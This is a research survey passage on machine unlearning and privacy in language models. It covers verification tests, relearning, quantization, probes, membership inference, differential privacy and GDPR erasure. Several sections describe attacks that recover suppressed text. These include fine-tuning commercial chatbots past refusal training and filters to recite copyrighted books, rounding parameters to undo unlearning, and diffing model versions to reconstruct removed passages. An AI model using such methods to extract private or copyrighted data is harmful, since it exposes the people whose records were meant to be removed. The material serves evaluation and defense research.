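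This is stronger evidence about pretrained text than TOFU or MUSE can provide, but it doesn't show how model size affects removal, because Wei and colleagues tested removal only on their largest model. Running the same test on Hubble's 1-billion-parameter model would be a good next experiment.

Such text is harder to remove for several plausible reasons. One is that training on many copies raises the probability a model gives each token. To bring a token's probability from 0.9 down to 0.5, unlearning has to reduce its log-odds by 2.2. Starting from 0.999, the reduction is 6.9, about three times as much. Larger models tend to give memorized tokens higher probabilities, so removing the same passage from a larger model will usually require a greater reduction.

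How a model learns the text could also affect how hard it is to remove. In TOFU and MUSE, researchers add the text last and remove it straight away, so unlearning may only need to reverse a recent change. In pretraining, the copies are spread among trillions of other tokens. Eichin and colleagues found that training on other text weakens the memorization of heavily copied passages and that further copies restore it. By the end of pretraining, the parameters that encode such a passage may also be important for much of the other text, so changing them could damage more of what the model has learned.

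Copies also appear in different contexts. A passage may follow a chapter heading on one page and a reviewer's comment on another, so preventing the model from reproducing it after one prefix may not prevent it after the other. Summaries and short quotations often remain in the retained data. Even a fully retrained model would learn something from these, so it is hard to say how much information about the passage the unlearned model should retain.

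The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between these explanations. In *PULSE* (2025), which tested models that process images and text, removing knowledge learned in fine-tuning reduced the model's general ability by at most about 10%, while removing knowledge learned in pretraining reduced it by more than 90%. The pretrained knowledge in that test wasn't necessarily verbatim text, so the figures may not apply to memorized passages. But they are a good reason not to assume that success on TOFU will carry over to a book that a model learned in pretraining.

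### Tests at 70 billion parameters

Of the studies discussed here, only *UCD* (2025) tested unlearning at 70 billion parameters. Its method, contrastive decoding, leaves the large model unchanged and adjusts its output probabilities using smaller auxiliary models that show how the forget set affects predictions. With Llama 2 13B models as the auxiliaries, Llama 2 70B came close to a retrained model on TOFU's forget set. Its utility score was about 62%, compared with about 45% for the retrained model.

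The same team, using a machine with eight high-end processors, could test methods that change parameters only on models with up to 13 billion parameters. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for a 70-billion-parameter model, which is about all the memory such a machine has. Training a small set of added parameters takes much less. Di Gennaro and colleagues did this for margin self-correction and got results on TOFU similar to those of full fine-tuning, so larger tests should be practical even for groups with limited computing power.

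Contrastive decoding could help a company that runs the model on its own servers, although the company has to run the auxiliary models too. It offers no protection once the company releases the parameters, because anyone who downloads the large model can run it without the auxiliary models.

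## Testing whether removed text is really gone

A developer needs more than one test to know whether a removal method worked, because a model can stop answering questions about a text and still complete sentences from it, as Krishnan and colleagues found. It makes sense to start with the tests that are easiest to run, because if the model fails one, the developer can skip the rest.

| Test, in order | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
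|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | The model still reproduces the passage by default | Sampling may still produce it |
| Extraction probability | Sampling will produce the exact words at a known rate | The model may produce a slightly altered copy |
| Near-verbatim probability | The model still produces close copies | A model that never saw the text might do the same |
| Comparison with a model retrained without the text | The removal left a trace, or did damage of its own | The text may return when someone changes the model |
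| Tests after changing the model, and of its internal activity | The parameters probably still encode something about the text | Someone may find a change that nobody has tested |

The first three tests should use several prefixes, both short and long.

### What a thousand samples can miss

Suppose removal has reduced a passage's extraction probability for a given prompt to 1 in 10,000. A tester who draws a thousand samples has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of never seeing the passage. It takes about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But if users send the prompt a million times, the model will output the passage about 100 times.

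A developer, or anyone else with the model's parameters, can compute the exact probability that the model will produce the removed text. Outsiders who can only read a chatbot's replies have to sample. If they draw a thousand samples and none contains the text, they can rule out probabilities above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) found that many unlearned models pass tests that use greedy decoding but fail under repeated sampling. One question in the MUSE news data asks which number will replace 666 on a bus route to Hel, in Poland. After unlearning with NPO, greedy decoding produced unrelated text, but one of 64 sampled answers contained the correct number, 669. According to the team, greedy decoding never picks the first token of the removed answer, but if sampling happens to pick it, the model predicts the rest with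 high confidence.

Leakage also depends on sampling settings. On TOFU, drawing more samples barely increased leakage when the software chose only from the most likely tokens, which together made up 20% of the probability, but increased it sharply when the software could choose any token. A company can test the settings it uses in its own product, but people who download an open-weight model choose their own.

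Near-verbatim tests are especially useful after unlearning, because a method that makes one exact string less likely could leave a copy that differs by one comma as likely as before. Even in models that had not undergone unlearning, Cooper and colleagues found passages whose exact suffix had a measured probability of zero while close copies had a total probability above 85%. But their search gives only a lower bound on that total, so a low near-verbatim result doesn't prove removal either.

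### Comparing with a model that never saw the text

In the bus example, Reisizadeh and colleagues also sampled 64 answers from a model retrained without the article, and one of those contained 669 as well. A model can guess the new number because it is close to the old one, so a correct answer among many samples doesn't prove that the removal failed.

Their results on TOFU show how large this effect can be. The table gives the share of questions for which at least one answer sampled from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model implied the correct answer.

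| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the text | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff, the team's own method | 0.1% | 4.1% |

NPO's 74.5% is only 12.3 points above the 62.2% that retraining gives. RULE-GradDiff, which repeatedly adds the model's leaked answers to the forget set, almost eliminates correct answers. A developer may want that result, but exact unlearning wouldn't produce it, because a model that gives the right answer much less often than chance would predict has learned to avoid it.

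Guessing matters much less for long verbatim passages, which a model retrained without the text should almost never reproduce. When no retrained model exists, the next best baseline is similar text from outside the training data. Cooper and colleagues, for example, used later books by the same authors. This baseline shows how much of a text the model can produce without having seen it, but not what the model would have learned about the removed text from reviews and quotations.

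### Brief retraining

One way to test whether a passage is gone is to train the model a little more after it stops producing the passage. If the passage returns after training on data that doesn't contain it, the parameters must still have stored it. A return after training on the passage itself is harder to interpret, because any model can learn a text by training on it.

In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a model with about 810,000 parameters to recall an invented secret, then edited it so that it no longer did. A single training step on the secret brought its probability back above 90%, but fifty steps on other text of the same kind never brought it above 0.26%.

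Rupa and Andy conclude from the first result that the edit had not removed the secret. That is plausible, but they don't report how many steps a model that had never seen the secret would need to learn it. Since the model is so small and the secret so short, it might also need very few. Lee and colleagues included this comparison when they tested how quickly models relearned Korean, which makes their evidence stronger. The second result is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that ordinary further training doesn't always undo a removal.

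Earlier work found that training on harmless text could bring back removed material, and attributed this to topics the two shared. For example, a model that had apparently forgotten a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after training on general descriptions of the characters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (February 2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues argued that shared sentence forms matter more than shared topics.

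In one experiment, researchers took a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that had learned TOFU's invented authors, and removed ten of the authors. They then tested whether further training would make the model give those authors' full names again. They trained one group of models on other facts about the same ten authors, such as where they were born, and another on questions about the names of different authors, worded almost the same as the test questions. After 50 steps of removal by gradient ascent, training on the other facts restored no names, while training on the similar questions restored them within a few steps.

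To explain this, Yoon and colleagues compared how much removal had affected two parts of each answer. It had made the standard wording, "The full name of the author is", much less likely, but had affected the name less. Training on similar sentences restored the wording, and the name came back with it. When they paraphrased the forget set into varied forms before removal, the effect on the two parts evened out. After 50 steps of removal, no names returned, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

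This is good evidence about short answers in a fixed format, but it's less clear that it explains why a passage from a novel returns, since the passage has no repeated template. Yoon and colleagues also reanalysed the Harry Potter tests, where meaningless filler restored about as much as text about the characters did. They point out that the two kinds of text were about equally similar in form to the test questions. But all the similarity scores were low (0.18 to 0.19, where identical sentences score 1), so sentence form may not explain the result.

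### Commercial models that recalled books after fine-tuning

The largest test of this kind used models that companies had trained not to recite books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose in an author's style. They then gave the models summaries of 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. No model was tested on books from its own fine-tuning data, and the prompts contained no passages from the tested books.

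The measure was the share of a book's words that the output reproduced in runs of at least five words, excluding phrases already in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36%, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels, the three models averaged 48.5% on books by 32 other authors. The best-recalled books reached 85% to 90%, with single runs of more than 460 words.

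The average overstates how much long text came back. About three quarters of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words, which can include ordinary phrases. Liu and colleagues compared the books with unrelated books and outputs, and found that chance matches could not explain the results. Long runs are still better evidence, and in GPT-4o's output, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

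Two further controls changed the fine-tuning data and tested recall of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, increased recall about as much as fine-tuning on Murakami's. Synthetic stories produced only a small increase and almost no long runs of verbatim text. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on text from the original training data reactivates what the model memorized during that training. The synthetic stories probably also differ from published novels in style, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

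Whatever the cause, the results indicate that the text was suppressed. Woolf's novels don't contain *The Handmaid's Tale*, so fine-tuning on them can't have supplied its sentences. The summaries didn't supply them either, since their overlap with the original passages hardly predicted how much a model reproduced. The sentences must already have been in the parameters when the commercial models were refusing to produce them.

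Llama 3.1 405B is an open-weight model, so the team could check this directly at each stage. The base model scored 92.0% on the same measure. Meta's chatbot version scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and between 49.7% and 80.3% after fine-tuning on Murakami.

However, the companies had trained these models to behave as chatbots, which is different from running an unlearning method on particular books. Yoon and colleagues found that refusal training is much easier to undo than unlearning. Liu's results therefore show what refusal training leaves behind in very large models, but not that NPO or margin self-correction would leave as much.

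### Reducing numerical precision

Developers often quantize a model, which means storing each parameter in fewer bits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. This can accidentally undo the removal of text. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe quantization as one of the easiest attacks on unlearning, since it needs no special prompts or further training.

The cause is rounding. As *QUAIL* (2026) explains, storing a parameter in N bits rounds it to one of a set of evenly spaced values, with

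spacing = (largest value − smallest value) / 2ᴺ.

Suppose parameters range from −0.8 to 0.8. The spacing between quantized values is then 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. If unlearning has moved a parameter by 0.002, it will round to a different value only about 2% of the time at 4 bits and 32% of the time at 8 bits. At 4 bits, rounding would erase most of the changes made by unlearning, leaving nearly the same parameters as in a quantized copy of the original model.

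Experiments on Llama 2 7B fit this explanation. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that unlearned models usually got much worse at 4 bits but stayed close to their full-precision results at 8 bits. Methods that protect a model's other abilities tend to make small changes to its weights, which rounding can erase. Gradient ascent had already ruined the model before quantization, which is why it seemed to survive.

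Some newer unlearning methods still work after quantization. Di Gennaro and colleagues found that margin self-correction kept recall low at 4 bits on both the news articles and the books in MUSE. *KUDA* (2026) reports that removed knowledge did not consistently return at 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit quantization did some general damage to the model. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) looks for parameter values where small changes in any direction leave the text forgotten, so that rounding does little to restore it.

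This failure is therefore a weakness of particular methods, and a developer can test for it at every precision people are likely to use. Deleting parameters to make a model smaller can have a similar effect. In one test on Llama 2 7B after NPO, deleting half the parameters raised the typical probability of a token in the removed text from about 6% to 20%.

### Probes of internal activity

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If it can recognize removed text, the model still processes that text differently from other text, whatever it outputs. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trains small decoders to turn the activations into answers. On held-out questions from TOFU, MUSE and a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, the decoders recovered removed information after various unlearning methods. The methods had mainly changed how the model converts its activations into output.

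Rupa and Andy designed a probe to detect memorization in general. They trained it to distinguish passages a model had memorized from similar passages the model had not, then tested it on a memorized passage that was not in the probe's training data. The probe worked on models from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and within the Pythia family its signal was about equally strong from 70 million to 1 billion.

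In their most informative test, Rupa and Andy took a small model that had memorized nine secrets and trained it to imitate a model that had memorized none. The secrets' probability fell to almost nothing, but the probe still scored 92%, compared with at most 66% on the model being imitated. This is consistent with the distillation results of Lee and colleagues, who trained a student with new random parameters, whereas Rupa and Andy started from the model that had memorized the secrets, so the probe could still read its old parameters.

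A positive probe result doesn't mean that anyone can recover the words. When Rupa and Andy removed the probe's direction from the activations, the probe's signal weakened sharply but the model kept reciting the text, so the probe and the recitation seem to depend on different things. A randomly initialized model, which can't have memorized anything, also produced more than half of the average signal in Pythia 70M, though not in the deeper layers.

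A low score can also mislead by suggesting complete erasure. A probe that chooses between two classes scores 50% by guessing. After Rupa and Andy applied one of their own removal methods, their probe scored 0%. The information was still there, because swapping the probe's answers would make them all correct.

They also found that in Pythia 70M, a probe trained on passages memorized in pretraining could not detect a secret added later. The two kinds of memorization look different inside the model, at least at that size, which matters for every benchmark that adds text by fine-tuning.

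Ideally, a probe would predict whether removed material can be brought back. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues looked for one in *The Geometry of Ignorance* (November 2026). They compared a model's activations for questions about a subject with those for the same questions without identifying names. If the model knew the subject, the differences pointed in similar directions. After unlearning, this pattern correlated only moderately with how easily an attacker could restore the knowledge, and whether the correlation was positive or negative depended on the kind of attack. The work also concerned facts, so it can't yet replace extraction tests for verbatim text.

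### Comparing the model before and after removal

All of these tests look at the unlearned model. Someone who also has the earlier version can compare the two, and the differences may reveal the text targeted for removal. That text stands out because unlearning makes it much less likely and is meant to change little else.

In October 2026, *TRACE* (2026) showed that this can expose whole passages even to someone who knows nothing about them in advance. The researchers fine-tuned models on benchmark texts, removed eight texts at a time and tried to reconstruct them from the two versions. These are the shares they recovered word for word after removal with NPO:

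| Model | TOFU | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 76.25% | 76.25% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.00% | – |
| StableLM 3B | – | 83.75% |
| Llama 2 7B | 93.75% | 95.00% |
| Mistral 7B | 90.00% | 94.44% |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.25% | 92.50% |

The models with 7 and 13 billion parameters exposed more of the removed text than the smaller ones, which the researchers attribute to better memorization. But most comparisons are between different model families. The only two sizes from one family, Llama 2 7B and 13B, gave about the same results, and both were already close to the maximum. Better evidence for the explanation is that training TinyLlama more on the texts before removal raised exact recovery from 51% to 84%.

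The leak also persisted when some of the conditions changed. With 128 texts removed at once, recovery from Llama 2 7B was still above 70%. Quantizing the unlearned model to 4 bits made almost no difference. Access to only the two models' output probabilities was still enough to recover 55% of the MUSE texts from TinyLlama. Exact retraining also leaked some text, but far less.

This matters most for open-weight models. A developer can publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies still contain the text, so the correction doesn't protect anyone from the people who have them. It could even make things worse, because comparing the two versions singles out a few passages from trillions of tokens. Someone who asked for their medical details to be removed might end up with less privacy than before. Combining removals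 with a full retraining should reduce this risk, and further training after the removal reduced it somewhat in the experiments.

### Which results vary model size

Few of these experiments can say whether removal is harder to verify, or easier to undo, in a larger model.

| Evidence | Models | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, exact and near-verbatim tests | 7 to 70 billion parameters, none unlearned | Varied; greedy decoding misses more passages in larger models |
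| Repeated sampling after unlearning | 1 and 7 billion, on different benchmarks | Not tested |
| Relearning a secret | About 810,000 | Not tested |
| Relearning through sentence forms | About 7 to 8 billion | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning and book recall | Three commercial models and Llama 3.1 405B | Not tested |
| Reduced precision | Mostly 7 billion | Not tested |
| Probes for memorization | 70 million to 7 billion | Varied for the signal before unlearning; little change from 70 million to 1 billion |
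| Before-and-after reconstruction | 1.1 to 13 billion | Varied; more exposure at 7 and 13 billion than at 1.1 and 3 billion |

The before-and-after study is the only one here that tests unlearned models of different sizes, and its largest has 13 billion parameters. Repeating the relearning and precision tests on several sizes of one model family would take fairly little compute and would show whether size affects how easily removed text can be recovered, which these studies leave open.

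### When suppression is enough

A company that runs a model on its own servers may reply that most of this doesn't matter. It keeps the parameters private, chooses their precision, controls who can fine-tune the model and can restrict access to old versions. It may argue that text still encoded in the parameters isn't a problem if users never see it.

This position is reasonable if the aim is only to stop the model from outputting the text. Relearning, rounding and before-and-after comparisons all require access that the company can refuse. The company can also filter the model's output, and a filter works the same way regardless of the model's size.

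But the company has to use that control, and Liu and colleagues were able to fine-tune GPT-4o and Gemini through the providers' own services. Google's filter blocked some of Gemini's output, including passages from Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*, yet the fine-tuned model still reproduced 41.6% of that book in runs of more than 50 words. Providers could reject fine-tuning data about a removed subject, but Yoon and colleagues warn that harmless-looking data with a similar sentence structure would be much harder to spot. Ordinary prompting has also extracted long passages from commercial systems without fine-tuning.

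A company relying on suppression should therefore test the whole service, with its filters and real sampling settings, and test fine-tuned versions separately. Passing these tests would support the claim that the service rarely outputs the text, but would not show that the model has forgotten it. If the company later releases the parameters, it would need to test the model again without the filters and access rules.

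## Giving a privacy guarantee as models grow

Extraction and relearning tests can show only that particular attacks failed. To promise people that a model won't expose their records, a developer needs a limit that holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet. Training a model to meet such a limit takes a lot of computation and makes the model less capable. The largest published model trained this way from scratch has only 1 billion parameters.

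### Inferring whether a record was in the training data

Membership inference means judging from a model whether a given record was in its training data. It matters even when nobody can extract the text. If a clinic trains a model only on the records of its HIV patients, finding out that someone's record was among them reveals their diagnosis. Membership inference can also succeed where extraction fails. On some of Morris and colleagues' models, it scored 0.97 while the extraction rate was zero.

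The simplest version uses the model's loss. A model usually predicts a passage better after training on it, so the tester chooses a cutoff and assumes that every passage with a lower loss was in the training data. Morris and colleagues measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged passages that really were training data with the share of training passages that the tester flagged. A score of 1 is perfect, and they treat 0.5 as guessing. They fitted this law:

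score = ½ × (1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))),

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and r is proportional to dataset size divided by the model's capacity. (The published formula has this ratio upside down, but only this version fits their predictions.) Since capacity is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, r works out to about 15 times the number of training tokens per parameter.

They then checked the law on two models larger than those they had fitted it to:

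| Training tokens per parameter | Predicted score | Observed, 124 million parameters | Observed, 1.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3.2 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 7.0 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

The predictions are close except in the middle, where the curve is steepest. At 20 tokens per parameter, the formula already gives less than 0.501. Morris and colleagues conclude that this attack can't work on the average passage in modern models, which train on 100 or more tokens per parameter.

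With a fixed corpus, a larger model is easier to attack, but the effect is far too small to matter at current sizes. On 15 trillion tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model has 1,875 tokens per parameter and a 70-billion-parameter model has 214. The formula predicts that the attack would fail on both, and that its score would reach 0.55 only at about 2 trillion parameters. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the predicted score stays the same.

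### A stronger attack

A loss cutoff is a weak attack because some passages are easy to predict whether or not a model has seen them. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used a much more expensive attack that corrects for this:

1. Train 128 reference models of the same design as the target, each on a random half of a pool of passages.
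2. For the passage in question, collect the losses of the reference models that trained on it and of those that did not.
3. See which group the target model's loss resembles more.

They trained more than 4,000 models in total. Their measure was AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training passage above a random unseen one, so guessing scores 50%. These are the results for models trained once on 20 tokens per parameter:

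| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 59.2% |
| 85 million | 69.9% |
| 140 million | 68.3% |
| 302 million | 68.9% |
| 489 million | 54.7% |
| 604 million | 65.4% |
| 1,018 million | 55.3% |

The attack beat guessing at every model size, even though the law of Morris and colleagues predicts almost no success at this ratio of tokens to parameters. So the law describes the limits of attacks that use a loss cutoff, not of membership inference in general.

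The table shows no clear trend with size. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal scores because the data grew in proportion to the model. They suspect that small differences between training runs explain some of the variation. When they trained every size on the same 8.3 million passages, larger models were consistently easier to attack.

Repeating training data also helped the attacker. For a 44-million-parameter model trained on the same total number of tokens, AUC was 62.0% after one pass through the full dataset and 74.4% after two passes through half of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, AUC rose from 57.3% to 79.7% over ten passes.

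### Why a low average doesn't protect everyone

Suppose an attack identifies 1,000 of a million training records with certainty and can only guess about the others. Its AUC is 50.05%, almost the same as random guessing, but the 1,000 people whose records it identified have no protection.

Real attacks also succeed more often on some passages than on others. Hayes and colleagues found that the easiest passages to identify tended to be longer, contain more unusual words and come late in training. The number of copies can matter even more. In the Hubble experiments, a loss-based test barely beat guessing for passages with one copy but was perfect for those with 256. An average over a corpus where most passages occur once would hide this difference.

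Extraction tests and membership inference attacks don't find the same records. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 passages that their membership inference attack ranked highest for the 140-million-parameter model, and 713 were training data. Yet extracting even the easiest of those 713 would have taken about 230,000 tries for a 90% chance of success. A developer therefore can't substitute one kind of test for the other.

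Model size creates a more practical problem, because the stronger attack needs reference models as large as the target. For a target with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, training 128 reference models would take about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Hardly anyone will pay for that, so reports that membership inference failed on a large model will usually be based on weaker attacks.

### Limiting every attack at once

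Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. In the definition that McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) use in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, a training procedure A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) in S] + δ

for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for every set S of possible results. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stronger guarantee. The δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that break the limit set by ε.

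The formula has the same form as the definition of approximate unlearning. A model that satisfies it is already close to one trained without the record, so the developer can meet the definition of approximate unlearning for any single record without changing the model.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer used a particular record. Ignoring δ, nothing they learn from the model can multiply the odds by more than e^ε. With ε = 2, the odds can rise from 1:1 to at most 7.4:1, a probability of 88%. Someone who started at 1% could reach at most 7%.

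The guarantee weakens quickly when a record has several copies, because ε grows in proportion to their number:

| Copies of the record | ε for all copies together | Highest belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

With ten copies, the guarantee puts practically no limit on an attack's success. These figures are upper bounds, so an actual attack might still do much worse.

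A differential privacy guarantee also holds after later changes to the model. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that no computation on the trained model can weaken it unless the computation uses the private data again. Rounding the parameters or fine-tuning on unrelated text can bring back text after ordinary unlearning, but neither can push exposure past the limit set by differential privacy. If the developer trains on the same records again, the privacy losses add up.

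### How private training works

The usual method changes ordinary training in a few places:

1. Draw a random batch of training sequences.
2. For each sequence separately, compute its gradient, which shows how to change every parameter to predict that sequence better.
3. Clip the gradient. If its length exceeds a fixed limit, shrink it to that limit, so that no sequence can have more than a known influence on the step.
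4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise to every entry, to mask the contribution of any one sequence.
5. Update the parameters using the noisy average.
6. Calculate the total ε from the amount of noise, the batch size, the number of steps and the number of records.

The noise only has to mask one sequence, so averaging over a larger batch makes the noise smaller relative to the gradient the sequences share. A larger model makes the noise relatively larger, because every parameter gets its own noise while clipping holds the gradient to the same maximum length. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so 100 times as many parameters make it ten times as long. This probably helps explain why private training favours small models.

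### The best model size under a privacy budget

McKenna and colleagues measured this by training BERT models, which learn to fill in hidden words, at sizes from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and with 18 levels of noise. They used the results to work out how best to use a given amount of computation.

With a training budget of 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. For ε between 1 and 10, the recommended ratio is 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter instead of the usual 20. As ε decreases, the best model gets smaller and trains on larger batches for fewer steps, though this trend is slight when the computing budget is small.

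For a given dataset and privacy guarantee, more computation eventually stops reducing the loss. With records from 100 million people and ε = 1, the loss hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. To reduce it further, a developer has to collect records from more people or accept a weaker guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a 1-billion-parameter model well would take records from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

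At their recommended ratios, a 70-billion-parameter model would have to process between 70 trillion and 7 quadrillion tokens, or about 5 to 470 passes through a 15-trillion-token corpus. This is a very rough extrapolation, since the model is 90 times as large as any they trained. But even the low end would take about five times as much computation as ordinary training on that corpus.

### VaultGemma

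Google used these scaling laws to train VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters released in September 2025. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training ran for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch, or 53 trillion tokens in total and 53,000 per parameter. The same computation could have trained an ordinary model with 3.5 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

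Training VaultGemma with differential privacy made it much less capable. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 from 2019. The tests cover school science (ARC-E), choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) and general knowledge (TriviaQA).

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
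| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.4% of Gemma 3's. VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, even though the Wikipedia articles were newer than GPT-2 and were probably in VaultGemma's training data.

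They also trained small GPT-2 models on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, the models learned none of them, even after 900 presentations. This experiment used only 30 facts, so a large corpus with very large batches could give better results. But the loss of knowledge is hard to avoid, because the noise added to hide rare private details also hides rare useful facts.

### What VaultGemma's guarantee covers

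The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a person's address appears in 20 sequences, it counts as 20 records. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. A novel of 600,000 characters spans about 150 sequences, so the guarantee provides almost no assurance for the book as a whole. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that the model has essentially not learned a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many.

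If a model would almost never produce a passage without having seen it, and the passage is in only one training sequence, the guarantee keeps its extraction probability, averaged over the randomness in training, below about 10⁻¹⁰. If the passage is in ten sequences, the standard calculation gives a limit of about 0.8%, because δ also grows with the number of copies. This limit is above the usual 0.1% threshold for extraction.

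Sinha and colleagues sampled about a million training passages, prompted VaultGemma with 50 tokens of each, and found that it never reproduced the rest exactly or nearly exactly. Earlier Gemma models all had detectable rates of memorization. But a sample like this contains few heavily repeated passages.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested models on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of about the same size and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. This result doesn't contradict VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which is very weak for a passage that occurs five times.

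Some of the 7.6% may be good guessing, since GPT-2 completed 6% of repeated Pile passages without training on the Pile. Diwan and colleagues did not run the same test on unseen text, and they couldn't confirm that these passages were in VaultGemma's training data. But VaultGemma also completed the second half of a long random-looking code, which is very hard to explain without memorization.

No model larger than VaultGemma that was trained privately from scratch appears to have been released in 2026. In a June talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) still used VaultGemma as the example of differential privacy at production scale. Developers can fine-tune larger models privately, as Ramesh and colleagues did with a 6-billion-parameter model. But this protects only the fine-tuning data and does not remove what the model memorized in pretraining.

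### Whether erasure rights reach the model

Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw their consent or an organisation has used the data unlawfully. A developer's stored corpus can clearly contain personal data, but the right to erasure extends to a trained model only if the model itself contains personal data, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information.

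In *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), the Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection argued that language models store no personal data. A name such as "Mia Müller" enters the model as fragments ("M", "ia", "Mü", "ller"), and training keeps only statistical relationships between them. On this view, people can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not from the model. The commissioner added that extraction attacks may take disproportionate effort or break the law, and that such attacks would not make the data personal.

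The argument about fragments is weak because any digital file consists of fragments, and the person cares whether someone can put their record back together. Models have reproduced random identifiers and almost an entire novel. The argument about effort is better, but it depends on the model. Extraction may be laborious through a chatbot with filters, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can compute the probability of a passage directly.

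The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different position five months later. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone could extract any person's training data directly from it must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that queries could produce that data, intentionally or not. Authorities should consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

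This test applies to each person, so an average can't satisfy it. The EDPB also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks tried.

In July 2026 the board adopted draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for a consultation that ran until 30 October. According to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the draft follows a recent ruling of the EU's highest court under which the same data can be personal for one party and anonymous for another. Once final, the guidelines would replace the 2014 guidance that the board told authorities to apply to models. A memorized medical record without a name might then be personal data for a hospital that can match it to a patient, and anonymous for a stranger with the same model. This could help a company that keeps its model private, but it helps much less with an open-weight model, since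 the developer can't know who holds it or what else they know.

### Evidence a controller could offer

The organisation responsible for the data, which the GDPR calls the controller, has to demonstrate that its model is anonymous. The EDPB's list of possible evidence includes how the controller selected and filtered data, the results of attacks on the model, the ratio of training data to parameters, and differential privacy. Model size affects each of these differently.

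| Evidence | Main weakness | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Records of leaving a person's data out | Copies on other pages | The model needs fewer missed copies to memorize the data |
| Extraction tests on the person's own records | Covers only the prompts and methods tried | Results from a smaller model don't carry over |
| Membership inference with reference models | Results for one record vary between training runs | The reference models become too expensive |
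| Ratio of training data to parameters | Describes the average record | The ratio falls if the corpus stays the same |
| Differential privacy | Usually protects a sequence, not a person | The same ε means the same guarantee, but it costs more |

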